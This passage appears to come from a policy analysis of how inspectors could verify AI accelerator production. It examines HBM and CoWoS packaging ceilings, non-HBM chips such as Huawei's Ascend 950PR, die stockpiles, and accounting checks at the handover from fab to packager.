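HBM limits the number of GPUs to 1.47 million. These contain 2.94 million dies, so 1.06 million of the dies TSMC made are not in working GPUs. Inspectors would ask whether those dies were scrap, stock or part of an undeclared program.

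Failed packages explain very little of the gap. At a yield of 98 percent, 30,000 packages would fail, with 60,000 dies inside them. If Nvidia attributed the whole gap to failed packages, it would have to claim that it started 2 million packages and lost more than a quarter of them. Those 2 million packages would have used 16 million HBM stacks, but Nvidia received only 12 million.

The most likely explanation, and the easiest to check, is that the remaining million dies are in stock. At 40 good dies per wafer, they would fill 25,000 uncut wafers, or 1,000 lots. Inspectors could count the wafer carriers, open a random sample and seal the rest until more HBM arrived.

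They would also have to allow for unfinished GPUs. At 1.47 million a year, Nvidia would finish about 28,000 a week. If testing and packaging take 9 to 12 weeks, some 510,000 to 680,000 dies would be in process at any time. The packager's declaration should therefore include opening and closing work in progress, as the fab's does.

If the dies were neither scrap nor in stock, inspectors would look for the missing memory. Rubin's dies work only with HBM, so a hidden program using a million of them would need 4 million stacks, a third of the declared supply in the example. It would also need about 45,000 CoWoS wafers, which would be harder to notice from outside. Morgan Stanley puts Nvidia's CoWoS demand in 2026 at 780,000 wafers, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a Chinese article on the competition for CoWoS. That is 130,000 more than KeyBanc's figure, a difference of almost three times what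 the hidden program would use.

Even rough public data have revealed a large stockpile before. Epoch AI compared estimated HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 with what the four large designers used, and could not account for about $2.65 billion of a $7.5 billion market. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December. Samsung's estimated exports to China that month would explain roughly half to two-thirds of the gap. In the next quarter, the unexplained amount fell to $940 million. Epoch AI warns that such gaps also include purchases by other buyers and errors in its model, so a gap justifies investigation but doesn't prove diversion.

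### Accelerators without HBM

The HBM ceiling does not limit accelerators that use other memory, and Huawei is now making such chips in large numbers. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, half of them the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to the low-power kind in phones. Huawei seems to have chosen this memory because HBM was scarce.

The 950PR is slower than Nvidia's chips but still well above the US threshold. It performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half that of an H100. An inspector who counted only HBM would miss all 750,000 planned units, which together would match roughly 380,000 H100s and provide about 43 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production.

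Counting the other memory would not help much. Each 950PR has 128 gigabytes, so 750,000 of them need as much memory as 8 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. Companies sell more than a billion phones a year, so a difference of 8 million could easily look like a change in demand. The package is a better clue, because a purported photograph shows two compute dies with what appear to be input-output dies beside them.

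A single-die accelerator could avoid the packaging ceiling as well. SemiAnalysis describes Nvidia's Rubin CPX as having 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the type of memory in gaming cards, and 60 percent of the arithmetic performance of the standard two-die Rubin GPU. A single die with GDDR7 can go into an ordinary package, so only the number of compute dies limits how many accelerators can be made. The same is true of Groq's first-generation processor, which has its memory on the die. For these products, inspectors would have to rely on examining the design in the fab and testing the finished chip.

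### Packaging lines with mixed products

"Advanced packaging" is too broad a category for a declaration, because TSMC has used one form, InFO, for iPhone processors since 2016. CoWoS is much more specific to AI but is becoming less so, as Nvidia also uses it for Vera host processors and switch chips. 华尔街见闻 reports a forecast of 5.75 million Vera processors on a little over 100,000 CoWoS wafers. That is up to 57 processors per wafer, compared with about 11 Rubin GPUs. If a packager declared 100,000 wafers for Vera but used them for Rubin, it could make about 1.1 million GPUs.

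CoWoS lines are packaging a wider range of processors. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors that run AI agents to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share. PC chips may also move to CoWoS. A headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Considering CoWoP (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Platform PCB) Package Starting With Rubin GR150 GPUs* describes the packaging of Apple's 2026 M5 Macs as preparation for a later move to CoWoS. The report is unconfirmed, but if Apple does move, a CoWoS line could have the same mixture of products as an N3 fab.

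Advanced packaging is also spreading to more companies. TSMC could reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026, and outside packagers could add 50,000 to 60,000, according to a press estimate relayed by TrendForce. On those figures, an inspector who visited only TSMC would miss between a quarter and a third of the combined capacity. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called its supply "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), so customers have good reason to look elsewhere.

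Chiam and colleagues list ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor among the alternatives. Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s for China. Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's EMIB process for some of their accelerators. EMIB connects dies through small pieces of silicon embedded in the package's base, so it needs no CoWoS wafers. A ceiling based on those wafers would therefore leave out every chip packaged with EMIB.

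A declaration should therefore count finished packages of each design instead of packaging wafers. It also needs a rule for shared work, because one company may mount the dies on the interposer and another may attach the interposer to the package's base. If both reported the same GPU, it would be counted twice. Nvidia is reportedly considering a design that removes this base and connects the interposer directly to the circuit board. A board maker would then do part of the packaging, and inspectors would need access to its factory too.

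### Dies in storage

Manufacturers can use stored dies to produce more accelerators in a year than that year's supplies would allow. The three ceilings must therefore include opening stocks as well as new deliveries. For the first declaration, inspectors would have to find and count everything made before the agreement began.

Huawei's stockpile shows how large the omission could be. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had about 13 million HBM stacks bought abroad, along with the roughly 2.9 million dies that Huawei got from TSMC. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies and eight stacks, so the dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs and the memory for about 1.6 million. SemiAnalysis gives a more realistic mix of 1.05 million 910Cs and 800,000 of the older 910B, which uses one die and four stacks. That mix would need 11.6 million stacks, so the estimated stocks of dies and memory are well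 matched.

Huawei did not need any new Chinese dies to build those accelerators. But SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and Patel and colleagues expected some of its 2025 output to remain unpackaged for lack of HBM. Dies keep for years in dry storage, so Huawei could use them in accelerators if it obtained more HBM, even long after the fab had stopped making them. These stockpiled dies would count towards a limit on dies when made, but an annual limit on finished accelerators would not restrict the stockpile.

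### The handover from fab to packager

A foundry can describe every die truthfully and still supply an undeclared accelerator program, because another company can combine small dies into a more powerful package. With this risk in mind, the Bureau of Industry and Security based its limits on the transistor count of the final package. For example, a die with a TPP of 1,500 is below every US threshold for AI chips, but four in one package would reach 6,000 and be controlled regardless of the package's size or market.

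The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection about timing applies when that count has to come from an OSAT, an outside packaging company, because the OSAT must attest to a package it has not yet built. The association asked the Bureau to drop the requirement when the foundry ships to an approved OSAT.

The association is right about the timing, but under its remedy the packager would never state what it intended to build. An agreement could instead have the packager declare the planned package before the wafers arrived and report the finished one afterward. Until that report came, the dies would stay in the most restricted class the design could belong to.

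The association's case for exempting prototype wafers has a similar weakness, because the customer can still choose how many dies to put in a package. The association argues that each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has added the contacts and cut the wafer, which reduces the risk of someone building a more powerful chip later. The small number of dies on these wafers is a better argument for an exemption.

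Sealed shipments would help inspectors confirm that the packager received the same wafers that the fab sent. The fab would close each carrier with a numbered seal that breaks on opening, and an inspector or camera at the packager would check the number. The seal would show whether anyone had opened the carrier on the way, but not whether the fab had loaded the right wafers. To check that, inspectors would need to watch some carriers being loaded or choose some at random to open on arrival.

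Both companies would then count the dies, and the packager's figures would have to balance:

$$\text{dies received} = \text{dies in working packages} + \text{scrap} + \text{stock} + \text{dies sent elsewhere}$$

A 25-wafer lot of Rubin dies, with 40 good dies per wafer, would contain 1,000 good dies. If the packager used them all, two per package, and 98 percent of the packages worked, it would have 490 GPUs and 10 failed packages. If it diverted 20 working GPUs and reported 470 GPUs and 30 failures, inspectors could ask to see all 30 failed packages, and it would have only 10 to show.

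Inspectors also need to count the dies that failed the wafer test. With about 60 dies per wafer, the lot would also contain 500 failed dies, and some might work well enough for a slower accelerator. If the tester had falsely rejected two good dies per wafer, the rejects would include enough good dies for 25 GPUs. Packagers often receive whole wafers and pick out the good dies, so the rejects leave the fab too. Inspectors could retest a sample of the rejects and watch the packager destroy the rest.

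Matching counts are less useful when TSMC both makes and packages the dies, because both figures come from the same company. The HBM suppliers could provide a more independent check. TSMC needs 4,000 HBM stacks to start 500 Rubin packages, and the suppliers' delivery records should show whether it received more.
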